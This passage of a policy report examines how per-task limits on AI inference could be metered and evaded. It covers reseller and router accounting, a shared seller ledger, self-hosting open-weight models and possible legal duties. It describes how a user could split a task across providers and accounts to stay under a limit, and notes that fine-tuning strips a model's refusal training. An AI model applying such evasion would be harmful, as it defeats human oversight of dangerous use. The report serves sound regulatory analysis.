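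Du and colleagues reduce the burden by having the provider make the commitment when it issues the receipt but create the proof only if an auditor asks for it. In a test with eight calls and proofs of limited scope, this cut the delay added to the customer's wait from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds. A regulator that audited one large task in a thousand would need proofs only for those tasks, but the provider would have to store the underlying data for every large task.

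Neither enclaves nor proofs can show that a provider has recorded all its work, because a perfectly metered machine gives no information about a second machine that runs the same model without a meter. This is their main weakness against undercounting, but it hardly matters for overcounting, since a provider can't charge for work it doesn't record. To find unrecorded work, a regulator would need to know which machines a provider has and what each is doing, and would have to inspect data centres as well as records.

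A national regulator might be able to check the counts of providers in its own country, since it can search premises, question employees and punish false reports. Governments that wanted to check each other's providers would have much less to rely on. Ansari finds that most of his mechanisms are ready only if the provider cooperates, and that none is adequate against a provider with the resources of a capable state.

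## Use spread over several accounts, resellers and providers

Even if a regulator confirmed every count at one provider, it would know only what that provider had served. Under Premise 4, that usage is the whole task, which is false if the customer also uses other accounts, companies or resellers for the task.

### People, accounts, organisations and tasks

Providers organise their records by account because they bill by account, but one person can open several accounts, and a company may put 1,000 employees on one. If the company sells an app that uses the model, requests from the app's users also reach the provider under the company's account.

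Software identifies itself to a provider with an API key, a secret string it sends with each request. DoiT's *The Gemini API key abuse fix is here* explains that Google's standard Gemini keys link a request to a project for billing and quota but don't identify the caller. Google is replacing them with keys tied to a service account, an identity for software. The new keys give more information about which program sent a request, but not about who was using the program or for what task.

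A provider can total the work in a hosted session or a Codex chat, but the total does not carry over when the customer opens a new one. Ansari rates account identity and request tracing as ready to use, but notes that they fall short of the know-your-customer checks banks use to establish who is behind an account.

### Who has to show identification

Opening an account usually requires few checks. OpenAI no longer asks new ChatGPT users for a phone number, but it does ask for one before a customer creates a first API key, according to its *What does phone verification look like?* Stricter checks apply in some cases. The table draws on OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, OpenAI's guide to Daybreak (its access programme for cybersecurity work), and a thread on Google's developer forum.

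| Company | Check | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Government ID, business documents or both | Certain products, features and models |
| OpenAI | Government ID and a physical security key | Individual access to Daybreak Blue |
| Anthropic | Government ID, with a selfie or business details in some cases | "A few use cases", including certain capabilities and routine checks |
| Google | Identity check on the billing account | In at least some cases, before prepaid Gemini credits work |

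The general guides from OpenAI and Anthropic don't name the models that require a check, but Daybreak is more specific. Approval for Daybreak Blue makes GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna refuse fewer cybersecurity requests, and people without approval can still use both models with the standard safeguards. The check therefore controls what a customer can ask about, not how much computation the customer uses.

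Google's check can block use altogether. In *Gemini API blocked because AI Studio identity verification is pending (Hackathon Deadline)*, Prepmind_AI asked why a project's requests were failing. A reply confirmed that prepaid credits don't work while a check on the billing account is pending, and suggested Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, as a workaround.

OpenAI's one rule aimed directly at multiple accounts lets an individual verify only one account or organisation. OpenAI may block people who try to verify more. If a law required verification for large tasks, this rule would stop one person from collecting several allowances at OpenAI under their own name, but they could still ask friends to verify or open an account at Anthropic.

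Fraud is a further problem. In February 2026, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

### One model, many sellers

A customer can buy the same Claude model from Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft or a smaller reseller, and what Anthropic sees depends on the seller.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells Claude in two ways. On Claude Platform on AWS, customers pay through AWS, but Anthropic processes the requests and manages the quotas, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS handles the payments, requests and quotas. Control over a customer's use is split even on Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic keeps the usage data in its own console but customers who want a spending limit have to use AWS's billing controls, according to AWS's *Feature support*. According to AWS's *Rate limits*, new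 customers' rate limits apply separately to each workspace, a subdivision of the account, so a customer with two workspaces gets two allowances.

Microsoft offers Claude through its Foundry service. Rajeswari (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, says Microsoft handles identity, billing and access to the API, while Anthropic handles the prompts and answers. This division still applies when the model runs in Microsoft's data centres, where Anthropic operates the service, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that the prompts and answers then stay on Microsoft's infrastructure, but Anthropic stores identifiers, usage and billing data on its own systems. Anthropic could probably combine this usage with that of its direct customers, but it would first have to work out which customers were in both groups.

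Google offers one version of Claude that it manages and another that Anthropic manages. Google's monitoring rules vary by model, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Google logs every prompt and response for Claude Fable and Claude Mythos and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. To use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, customers must also let Google share these logs with Anthropic. For recent Opus models, the same logging applies only to customers in a special cybersecurity programme. If a project used Fable for planning and Opus for the rest, Google might have the full text of only the planning. If the project lasted three months, the earliest logs would be deleted before it ended.

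Smaller resellers add another layer. DigitalOcean's *How to Use Reasoning with the Chat Completions and Responses API* shows that the cloud company gives customers its own access key. The company that supplies DigitalOcean with Claude probably sees all these customers' requests as coming from one customer, DigitalOcean.

| Where the customer buys Claude | Who knows the customer | Who sets the quota | Who holds the usage record |
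|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Google Cloud (Google managed) | Google | Google | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry (hosted on Azure) | Microsoft | Probably Microsoft | Anthropic, while Microsoft handles the bill |
| A smaller reseller | The reseller | The reseller | The reseller |

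If someone used 900,000 tokens of a Claude model through Anthropic's API and another 900,000 tokens of the same model through Bedrock, Anthropic's meter would show only half of the 1.8 million total.

Other companies also sell OpenAI's models. AWS made GPT-6 Astra generally available on 8 September, and customers can set up Codex to use the model there, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). A long programming job in Codex, OpenAI's own product, can therefore be metered by Amazon. OpenAI acknowledged in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it may have "less direct visibility" into users and their purposes when they come through another platform.

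Contracts can pass duties down a chain of resellers. Under Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, a company that resells the designated models must impose equivalent obligations on its own customers and give Google the right to enforce them. A law could use the same technique to require every reseller to keep records. But the records would still be in different places, so somebody would have to combine them.

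### Routing services

A routing service accepts requests under one account and forwards them to models from many companies. Databricks, a data and AI company, offers models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI and several open-weight models in one workspace. Its *Foundation Model APIs limits and quotas* lists separate default limits of 100,000 output tokens a minute for most of the leading models. A customer who divides a task among three of them can therefore generate 300,000 tokens a minute without exceeding any limit. Customers can also ask for a tenfold increase in each limit.

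Routers can hide a customer from the companies whose models do the work, but a router's operator sees the customer's combined use of all the models, which those companies don't. That makes routers a good place to enforce a per-task limit. Databricks already has suitable bookkeeping. If a request has an output cap of 500 tokens, the software sets aside 500 from the minute's allowance before accepting the request, then returns 150 if the answer takes only 350. A router could do the same with one allowance for a whole task, shared by every model, and refuse any request that exceeded what was left.

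The total would still include only the requests that passed through that router. A customer could open an account with a second router or send some requests directly to a provider. The records might also be hard to compare. For Claude models, DigitalOcean converts an effort setting into a fixed share of the output cap unless the customer states a reasoning budget. High effort means 80% of the cap, so it allows 8,000 reasoning tokens when the cap is 10,000 and 80,000 when the cap is 100,000.

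### Three accurate records and no breach

Suppose a law limits each task to one million output tokens, and somebody wants to search a large program for security flaws. They use 900,000 tokens at OpenAI, take the findings to Anthropic and use another 900,000, then finish with 900,000 at Google. The project has used 2.7 million tokens, nearly three times the limit, but each company's records show a task 10% below the limit.

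None of the companies has miscounted or lied, so the strongest audits and cryptographic proofs would confirm all three records. In general:

largest total without a recorded breach = limit per task × number of separate meters

Each provider, reseller or unlinked account has a separate meter. A customer using ten of them could use 10 million tokens if each allowed 1 million. A lower limit would make this less convenient but would not prevent it, since the customer could open more accounts.

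Providers might notice a customer who repeatedly stopped just short of the limit, as banks watch for payments kept just under a reporting threshold. But a single task of 900,000 tokens would not look suspicious, and many harmless tasks would end near that length by chance.

### What a customer loses by moving

Moving a task has drawbacks, mainly that its hidden reasoning doesn't move with it. OpenAI gives customers this reasoning only in a form they can't read, and only models in the same family can reuse it. GPT-5.6 Sol can continue from the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, but not from that of a GPT-5.5 model. When a customer switches families, OpenAI drops the earlier reasoning and the new model continues without it.

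A customer can move visible text to any provider. They can ask the first model to summarize what it has found, which approaches failed and what to try next, then give the summary to the second model with the relevant files. Reading a 20,000-token summary would cost 16 cents at GPT-6.2 Astra's input price. Copying the whole conversation would cost more, because the new provider has none of it cached. At the same price, reading 500,000 tokens costs $4, compared with 20 cents if the provider already has them cached.

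A summary leaves things out, so the second model will probably repeat some work. If each of the two moves in the example wasted 100,000 tokens, the customer would still get 2.5 million useful tokens, two and a half times the legal limit. Some of the repeated work may help, since another company's model may catch the first one's mistakes.

Splitting a task across providers is hardest when the work depends on a long chain of reasoning or on files and tools set up in a hosted session. Independent attempts at the same problem take almost no extra work to split because nothing has to be handed over. The customer can send the question to three providers at once and compare the answers.

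### A ledger shared by sellers

One remedy is for sellers to report usage to a shared ledger. When a customer started a large task, the seller would check the remaining allowance and report further use as the work continued. It wouldn't have to report after every request. If each seller reported after every 100,000 tokens, three of them working at the same time could overshoot the limit by about 300,000 tokens at most. A ledger for a trigger could be simpler, because sellers could report once a month and a regulator could add up the totals.

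The United States has tried something similar with pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that people can also use to make methamphetamine. Since 2006, federal law has limited buyers to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days, and sellers have had to check photo identification and log each sale. At first, shops often kept separate logs, so buyers could stay within the limit at each shop but exceed it overall, like the customer with three AI providers. Many states therefore required pharmacies to use a shared electronic register, which adds up a buyer's purchases at all participating pharmacies and alerts the seller to refuse a sale that would exceed the limit.

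Police discoveries of methamphetamine labs and related sites fell from about 24,000 in 2004 to about 7,000 in 2007, as state and federal restrictions took effect. They then rose to about 15,000 in 2010, partly because producers recruited groups of people who each bought the legal amount. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that electronic tracking had helped enforce the sales limits but had not reduced the number of labs. Discoveries did fall in Oregon and Mississippi after those states required a prescription.

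The register shows that competing sellers can enforce a combined limit at the time of sale. It also suggests that determined buyers will spread their purchases over more people. This might be easier for an AI user than it was for a methamphetamine producer, because a single program can run a task through any number of borrowed accounts, while each recruit has to visit a pharmacy in person. But there are far fewer sellers of leading AI models than there are pharmacies, and those sellers already record every sale electronically.

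A ledger for AI tasks would also have two problems that the pharmacy register avoids. First, most people buy cold medicine for themselves or their family, so a limit per person makes sense. Companies run many of the largest AI tasks, so a ledger would need to identify a company's subsidiaries and contractors as well as its employees. Second, the pharmacy limit covers everything a person buys in 30 days, so nobody has to decide which purchases belong together. An AI ledger could also use a monthly total, but like a usage quota, that wouldn't distinguish one large task from many small ones.

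To apply a limit per task, the ledger would have to link a project's use across sellers. Customers could evade a project number they supplied themselves as easily as a task identifier at a single provider, so sellers would have to compare what customers write. For one restricted Gemini model, Google Cloud reserves the right to break customers' text into anonymised fragments and look for patterns in them. Sellers could compare such fragments without exchanging whole conversations, but a customer could defeat the comparison by having a model rewrite the project notes before each switch to another seller.

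### The privacy cost

Even a ledger with no text in it would show which companies a person used, when and how heavily, and could expose a lawyer preparing a case or a business developing a product. Ansari regards monitoring individual requests as closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and considers it unresolved whether existing privacy laws would permit it. The ledger's location would also matter because, as he points out, the customer, the provider's headquarters and the data centre may all be in different countries.

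The ledger would also need a common identifier for each customer, which would change what providers do with identity documents. Anthropic tells customers that it uses verification data only to confirm who they are and doesn't share it outside the company and its fraud-prevention partners unless the law requires it, so a statute could require sharing for the ledger. Replacing passport numbers with ordinary digital fingerprints would give little protection, because a computer can quickly try every nine-digit number to find a match. Using a secret key to make the fingerprints would stop outsiders from doing this, but whoever held the key could still link a customer's use across sellers.

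If sellers reported only tasks above 500,000 tokens, most people, such as somebody asking for a recipe or help with a letter, would never appear in the ledger. But the customer with the 2.7-million-token project could also stay out of it by dividing the project among six accounts and using 450,000 tokens on each. A threshold of 100,000 tokens would force the customer to use at least 27 accounts, but it would also put many more ordinary programmers and researchers in the ledger.

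## Models run without a metering provider

Even a ledger with a very low threshold would record only tokens that somebody sells. A person who runs a model on their own or rented machines doesn't buy tokens, so there would be no sale to report. Premise 5 holds only if the users a government worries about don't do this, either because open-weight models are too weak for their purposes or because running one is too expensive or too much work.

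### What changes when the user runs the model

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is currently the leading open-weight model. Moonshot published its weights (the model's parameters) on 4 November 2026. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), anyone can download them from Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, and run the model independently.

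After downloading the weights, the operator loads them into a serving program, which accepts requests from other software much as a provider's API does. One such program, vLLM, is free. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives the eight-line command that starts Kimi K3, which is the predecessor of K3.1 Pro and the same size.

The operator then controls every setting that a provider otherwise would. Kimi K3 always reasons, at low, high or max effort, and the operator can choose max for every request. They can also set the output cap as high as the model's context window of about a million tokens allows, and run an agentic loop for weeks without a budget. The serving program can count tokens, and a company may well keep the counts to plan capacity, but the operator can switch off, edit or delete the log.

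A self-hosted model is in one way easier to check than a closed one, because vLLM returns the reasoning as readable text. An inspector could recount the tokens instead of estimating them statistically, as hidden reasoning requires, but only if the operator has kept the text and the inspector knows that the machine exists.

Self-hosting also removes the provider's identity checks and misuse filters. Some safeguards are part of the model itself, such as a trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Ansari points out that fine-tuning (training a finished model further on chosen examples) can remove those too. On a provider's platform, outside controls can still catch dangerous requests that a fine-tuned model no longer refuses, but a self-hosted model runs without those controls.

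### Three months behind, or seven

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. It counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model matched or exceeded its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines several tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on its release. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared.

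K3.1 Pro scored 337, about level with Claude Fable 5.1, while Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Earlier releases had similar delays, with DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind at launch and Kimi K3 95 days behind. Raschka adds that the labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

The average hides large differences between tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. A post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), identifies two tests on which the model does much worse. K3.1 Pro scored 39.4 on a set of expert questions without tools, against 65.8 for a commercial model, and 31.5 against 65.0 on rebuilding whole programs.

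Results from real use are also mixed. 问舟 (2026), *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reports that K3.1 Pro ranks first among open-weight models on Agent Arena but thirteenth overall. The ranking is based on more than 17,500 sessions in which people gave the model long agentic tasks.

The delay is longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores as high as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from K3.1 Pro's training before publishing the weights, which lowered the model's score on an internal exploit test from 90.5% to 81.0%.

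A limit on closed models would therefore restrict large tasks on the best models, but users could run equally large tasks on an open model that would have been among the best a few months earlier. They could also partly compensate for the weaker model by letting it think for longer, at least on tasks where extra thinking helps.

### A day's output from one machine

A machine that writes 1,000 tokens a second produces:

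1,000 × 60 × 60 × 24 = 86.4 million tokens a day

It would pass a limit of 10 million tokens in 2 hours and 47 minutes. The same day's output from GPT-6.2 Astra would cost $3,456.

Real machines can go faster than this. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) reports a test of K3.1 Pro on one machine with eight B300s, a recent type of GPU (the chip that does most AI computation). With 64 requests running at once, the machine generated 2,073 tokens a second, a rate of about 179 million a day. Spheron rents out GPUs, so it benefits if self-hosting looks attractive, but it publishes its method and its figures are specific enough for others to test.

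The main obstacle is memory, because the whole model has to fit on the GPUs even though it uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. The weights take 1.56 terabytes. Eight B300s have enough memory, at about 2.3 terabytes, but eight of the slightly older B200s fall 25 gigabytes short, so an operator using B200s needs 16. An operator using H100s, which are a generation older still, needs 32 GPUs in four machines, and they run the model very slowly because they can't compute directly in its compressed number format.

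| Hardware | Requests at once | Tokens per second | Tokens per day | Rent per day | Rent per million tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 B300s | 64 | 2,073 | 179 million | $1,294 | $7.22 |
| 32 H100s | 4 | 14 | 1.2 million | $1,690 | About $1,400 |

The rental prices are Spheron's on 12 November, for capacity it can take back without notice. The H100 result comes from a test of Kimi K3 on machines with slower connections and few simultaneous requests, so it somewhat understates what H100s can do. Even so, access to the newest chips may matter more to a self-hoster than access to the weights.

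SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* puts the rent at $2.26 to $3.00 per GPU per hour, less than half of Spheron's $6.74. It also reports 6,083 tokens a second per GPU, over 20 times Spheron's speed, but that figure includes the tokens the model reads. A self-hoster who had to report "tokens" could, like a provider, choose between very different numbers by including or excluding the tokens the model reads.

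A single chain of reasoning generates tokens much more slowly than the machine does in total. In Spheron's test, each of the 64 requests received about 32 tokens a second, or 2.8 million a day. vLLM reports 118 tokens a second for one user on 16 GB300s, or 370 with a small drafting model. At the faster rate, one uninterrupted chain would take seven and a half hours to reach 10 million tokens. Self-hosting is therefore best suited to running many attempts at a problem in parallel.

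Self-hosting is also a poor bargain for most people. Moonshot sells K3.1 Pro through its own API for $10 per million output tokens. At Spheron's rent, a machine has to generate 129 million tokens a day to match that price, which means running around the clock at 72% of its measured speed. The break-even point is lower for agentic loops, because Moonshot also charges for input. Still, someone who needs an occasional long answer has little reason to self-host unless they want privacy or to avoid a limit.

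### Why inference scaling cuts both ways

Ord argues that access to a model's weights, whether stolen or published, matters less when the model needs a great deal of inference to perform well. If inference per task grows a hundredfold, whoever has the weights still has to pay for that computation, and the same chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks. Open-weight models would then be less useful to their users and less worrying as a way for dangerous capabilities to spread.

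The exception is the weapon-seeker in Ord's example, who has only a few tasks to run. If each task takes 10 million tokens, a business completing 100,000 tasks a day would need about 5,600 B300 machines and pay $7.2 million a day in rent. Someone with five such tasks could finish them on one machine in under seven hours for about $360.

A few dangerous tasks can be cheap to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a security experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them in an update. The cost was roughly $1,000. Even if each attack cost that much, the total would be about $6,000, which a small criminal group could afford.

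A per-task limit exists to catch somebody who spends unusually heavily on one problem, so that person matters more than the typical user. The cost of running a model at scale is more reassuring about open-weight models enabling mass fraud or large automated workforces than about that person.

What a government can see of unmetered use depends on who controls the hardware and the model.

| Case | Who can count the tokens | What others can observe |
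|---|---|---|
| Owned hardware | The owner | Chip purchases, possibly electricity use |
| Rented hardware | The customer | The cloud company sees the account, the type of machine and the hours |
| A developer's own models | The developer | Whatever the developer publishes or a law obliges it to disclose |

### Hardware the user owns

Renting eight B300s for a year at Spheron's November rate would cost about $472,000. An organisation with constant work would consider buying a machine at that price, but an individual with one project would not. The most likely owners of hardware for the largest models are therefore companies, universities and governments. These owners are easier to find than an anonymous account holder, and a law could require them to keep token logs. But an inspector checking the logs would have to visit the machine and trust that its software had recorded everything.

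Smaller models are much harder to oversee. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b takes up about 10.5 gigabytes when stored at four bits per parameter, so it fits on a good gaming graphics card. No government could realistically inspect every computer with such a card. Ansari lists the movement of capabilities onto consumer hardware among three reasons why training compute no longer determines what a model can do, and says that it changes where regulators could intervene.

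These small models can't do what K3.1 Pro does, and K3.1 Pro is far too large for any home computer. So for now, a government could focus on machines with more than about 1.5 terabytes of GPU memory. It would need to revise that threshold often, because developers keep making smaller models more capable.

### Rented hardware

A company that rents out GPUs meters machine hours, not tokens. Spheron charges $53.92 for an hour on eight B300s whether the customer's model writes 7.5 million tokens in that time or none. Its billing records give only an upper bound:

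tokens written ≤ hours rented × tokens per hour at full speed

Ten hours on that machine therefore produces at most about 75 million output tokens at the speed Spheron measured, though other settings might be faster. The record doesn't show whether the customer used the time for one enormous task, thousands of small ones, or training their own model. But machine hours avoid the problems of hidden reasoning and different tokenizers, and they track the available computation quite closely.

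Several researchers have proposed giving cloud companies a part in regulation. As Ansari summarises their work, Egan and Heim argued in 2023 that the United States should require these companies to identify customers who develop advanced AI. In 2024 Heim and colleagues extended the idea, suggesting that cloud companies could secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules.

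These proposals grew out of concern about training. Ansari notes that training customers are usually large, identifiable and committed to long jobs, while requests to a provider's API are small, frequent and often automated. Self-hosting on rented machines falls between the two. Rentals of eight B300s are far rarer than API requests, so checking each customer's identity would be practical. A customer also can't avoid the check by renting one GPU from each of eight companies, because running a model of this size requires the GPUs to exchange data constantly, which isn't practical between distant data centres.

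However, a threshold designed for training would miss even very large inference tasks. Writing 10 million tokens with K3.1 Pro takes about:

2 × 104 billion × 10 million = 2.1 × 10^18 FLOP

This figure leaves out attention, but President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report a training run at 10^26 FLOP, which is almost 50 million times higher. Even several times the figure would be far below that threshold. At Spheron's measured speed, the task would take 80 minutes and cost about $72. To notice it, a cloud company would have to keep records of practically every rental of a machine that size.

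American rules currently fall far short of this. In January 2024 the Commerce Department, acting partly under Biden's order, proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained certain large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Ansari's September 2026 comparison of thresholds lists no federal replacement. The proposal would have revealed little about inference anyway, because the reports concerned training.

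An identity rule for rented GPUs would still deny anonymity to people who can't buy a machine and give investigators a record to consult after an attack. It couldn't enforce a per-task ceiling, because the cloud company doesn't know how many tokens a task has used. To find out, the company would have to examine the software on the rented machine, and many customers rent one precisely to keep their data private. A customer could also rent from a company in a country without the rule.

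### Developers' use of their own models

The companies that build the models may be the largest users that are unmetered in the legal sense, because a law that limited what providers sell would not cover use by their own staff.

That use is large and growing quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), dated 18 November, reports that the median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. The median in August was a little over $600, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). This fourfold rise fits the estimate in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The heaviest users reach $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

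At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, $2,400 would buy 60 million output tokens, or 6 billion tokens read from the cache. The true mix is probably somewhere in between, because coding agents reread a great deal of text. The figures are also per person, and a researcher may run many agents on separate problems in a day, so even $23,000 doesn't prove that any single task was unusually large. A regulator who wanted to apply a per-task limit to OpenAI's staff would need figures broken down by task.

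OpenAI could presumably provide a count of its internal token use, since it must already count tokens by person and by model to value each researcher's use at list prices. Internal use is therefore metered, but no outsider receives the count. Extending a reporting duty to internal use would take little new technology, unlike counting tokens on a machine rented by a stranger.

The EU may have part of a legal basis for such a duty. Ansari cites work by Pistillo showing that the AI Act applies to internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions. But nobody has worked out in detail what the Act's obligations would mean for inference inside a company.

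One reason to cover developers is that their staff can use models before the public can, and with fewer restrictions. Another is that developers use inference to make new models. Ord describes reports that OpenAI trained o3 partly on the output of many runs of o1. In such a case, the developer uses a large amount of inference once and trains a new model on the output, and customers then get better answers from fewer tokens. A limit on customers' tasks would not apply to the computation that produced the improvement. Ord warns that this kind of scaling could leave policymakers with less insight into the most advanced models.

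But a strict ceiling would also do harm. Developers use the same agents to test models for dangerous behaviour and to look for ways to make them safer, and OpenAI expects an automated AI researcher to work on alignment as well. Stopping a long safety evaluation at 10 million tokens would work against the purpose of a safety law. A trigger seems better suited to developers, since the work could continue and the regulator would know about it.

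### Would a limit push users away from providers?

If a law covered only metered providers, some users who reached the limit would look for a way around it. Ansari cites two authors who expect this kind of problem. Alexander argues that efficient open-weight models make control through a few cloud companies partly obsolete, and Gomes argues that restricting access to open-weight models without also governing hardware only moves the risk elsewhere.

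Self-hosting has become easy enough for this to be a serious concern. According to Spheron's tutorial, getting Kimi K3 running on four rented machines takes about 50 minutes, most of it for the download, and a single B300 machine is simpler to set up. A company with a 50-million-token task and a limit of 10 million could run it on a rented B300 machine for about $360 if the work ran well in parallel. The same output from GPT-6.2 Astra would cost $2,000, so the company would also save money if the weaker model could do the job.

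But many users would probably not go that far. They could shorten the task, split it between accounts or buy access to an open-weight model from a company that hosts it. SemiAnalysis reports that one such host, Fireworks, already processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Hosts bill by the token like other providers, so a well-drafted law would cover them, and a user who moved from Claude to a hosted Kimi model would still be subject to the limits.

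The form of the limit would affect which users left metered providers. A ceiling would give everyone with a very large task a reason to leave, including mathematicians and software companies. A trigger would mainly put off people who wanted to avoid a report or an identity check, since most businesses would accept some paperwork to keep using a better model. Fewer users would therefore leave under a trigger, but a higher proportion of them might be the ones the law was meant to find.

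No country has imposed such a limit, so there is no direct evidence of how many users would move. Providers' own quota changes offer a partial test. For example, OpenAI brought back five-hour limits in August for Plus subscribers but not for Pro subscribers. A researcher with the right data could have checked whether use of open-weight models increased more among Plus subscribers. But this would mostly measure switching between services, since few people on a $20 plan would rent eight B300s to run a model themselves.

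If tasks suddenly bunched just below the limit after a law took effect, that would show that users were responding to it, but not where they had moved the rest of their work. Counting downloads of model weights would help little, because a single copy can serve any number of tasks. GPU rental prices would also be unreliable evidence. Spheron saw the price of H100s double in an afternoon while it was writing its guide, with no such law in force.

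Tracking the same customers through AI providers' usage records and cloud companies' rental records would give better evidence. If companies that had often run tasks above the limit began renting large GPU machines soon after it took effect, and similar companies with smaller tasks did not, the most likely explanation would be that the limit had led the first group to self-host. Introducing the limit first in one country or for one group of customers would strengthen the comparison, because AI use is growing so fast that self-hosting would increase even without a limit. Researchers could match the records only if both the providers and the cloud companies identified their customers in compatible ways, and the data would still miss users on their own hardware or on a foreign cloud.

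## What a law could require of providers that already meter

A law on providers that already meter would not cover people who run models themselves, but it could cover the many large tasks that people still run through those providers. The table lists four duties the law could impose, from least to most demanding.

| Duty | What providers already have | What somebody would have to build |
|---|---|---|
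| Keep usage records | Token counts for each request, including hidden reasoning | A common definition, a link between the requests in a task, a retention period |
| Declare the maximum reasoning budget | A published output cap for each model | A maximum for a whole task |
| Take on duties when a task passes a threshold | Running totals for hosted sessions, identity checks for some products | Totals for loops that customers run, a reporting channel, staff to read the reports |
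| Refuse to go past a ceiling | Exact stops for one request, pauses for hosted sessions | Limits that customers can't raise, a legal definition of a task, a way to grant exceptions |

### What current law says about inference

None of the main AI laws in Europe or the American states seems to impose a duty based on the inference compute spent on a task. Ansari found no such duty in the EU's AI Act. The accompanying code of practice does cover inference compute, but it doesn't require anything to be done when one customer uses a great deal.

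California's law uses compute and revenue thresholds to decide which companies must meet its transparency requirements, as Ord notes. The compute threshold applies to training compute. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws about large developers of frontier models, and neither appears to contain a duty that depends on how much inference a customer uses.

A government might not need a new statute for the milder duties. Caparelli Piochi, who presented three proposals on inference at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, suggests adding them to the EU code as technical annexes. National AI safety institutes could adopt them by updating their test procedures. This would be quicker than legislation, but signing the code is voluntary, so this approach would suit a duty to disclose much better than a cap on compute per task.

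### Keeping usage records

Every large provider already creates a usage record for each request, so a record-keeping duty would mainly specify which fields to keep and for how long. The essential fields are the date, the account, the model, the effort setting, the number of output tokens (including thinking tokens), and a task identifier. Each record takes a few hundred bytes, so a billion of them would fit on an ordinary hard drive.

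Providers' existing logs serve other purposes. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, according to Ansari, and approved customers can arrange for it not to store their content. A three-month project would outlast the default period. But a regulator wouldn't need the prompts and answers in those logs to add up tokens, so a law could require providers to keep token counts for a year or two without changing their rules on content.

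The task identifier is the only hard part. Without it, a regulator would have billions of unconnected requests and could not tell one long agentic loop from separate requests by many people in an office. A first version of the duty could cover only cases where providers already keep a running total, such as Anthropic's hosted sessions and OpenAI's Codex chats.

Each quarter, providers could publish the number of sessions above one million, 10 million and 100 million tokens, without naming anyone. Even these counts would be useful, because little public information exists on how many tasks pass 10 million tokens or what kinds of customer run them. Without such figures, a legislature would have little evidence for choosing a threshold.

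Caparelli Piochi would go further for high-risk applications and have providers log the full reasoning, which auditors could read on request. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, which is a known problem for anyone searching such logs for dangerous intentions. It doesn't undermine token counts, because misleading reasoning also uses computation. The stronger objection is that full logs would store the material customers most want to keep private.

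### Declaring a maximum reasoning budget

Caparelli Piochi starts from three gaps in current rules. A developer can keep a model's training below a legal threshold and make up the difference with inference. Safety tests run at one inference budget may be a poor guide to how the model performs at a higher one. Auditors can't see hidden reasoning and can't rely on the reasoning they do see.

The proposed "inference budget declaration" addresses the first gap by having a provider state the largest reasoning budget that a customer can set for a single call. The poster's example of why this matters is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a third of the EU's threshold, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1.

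Providers could comply almost immediately, because they already publish the figure or something close to it. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the obvious figure to use would be their maximum output of 128,000 tokens.

The provider's declared figure of 128,000 tokens describes one call, but Caparelli Piochi writes that a single agentic task can involve hundreds. A task with 300 calls could generate up to 38.4 million tokens, or 1.5 million if the calls averaged 5,000 each. A customer who asked one short question might use 500. The provider would declare 128,000 in all three cases.

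In the AI Security Institute's mathematics experiments, a declaration of 16,000 reasoning tokens per request would have been accurate, but a whole attempt could use 10 million tokens, 625 times the declared figure.

The poster also states that total inference can far exceed the computation used to train the model. That is plausible for all of a model's users together. For a single task it is wrong by a wide margin. DeepSeek-R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so 300 calls of 128,000 tokens would take:

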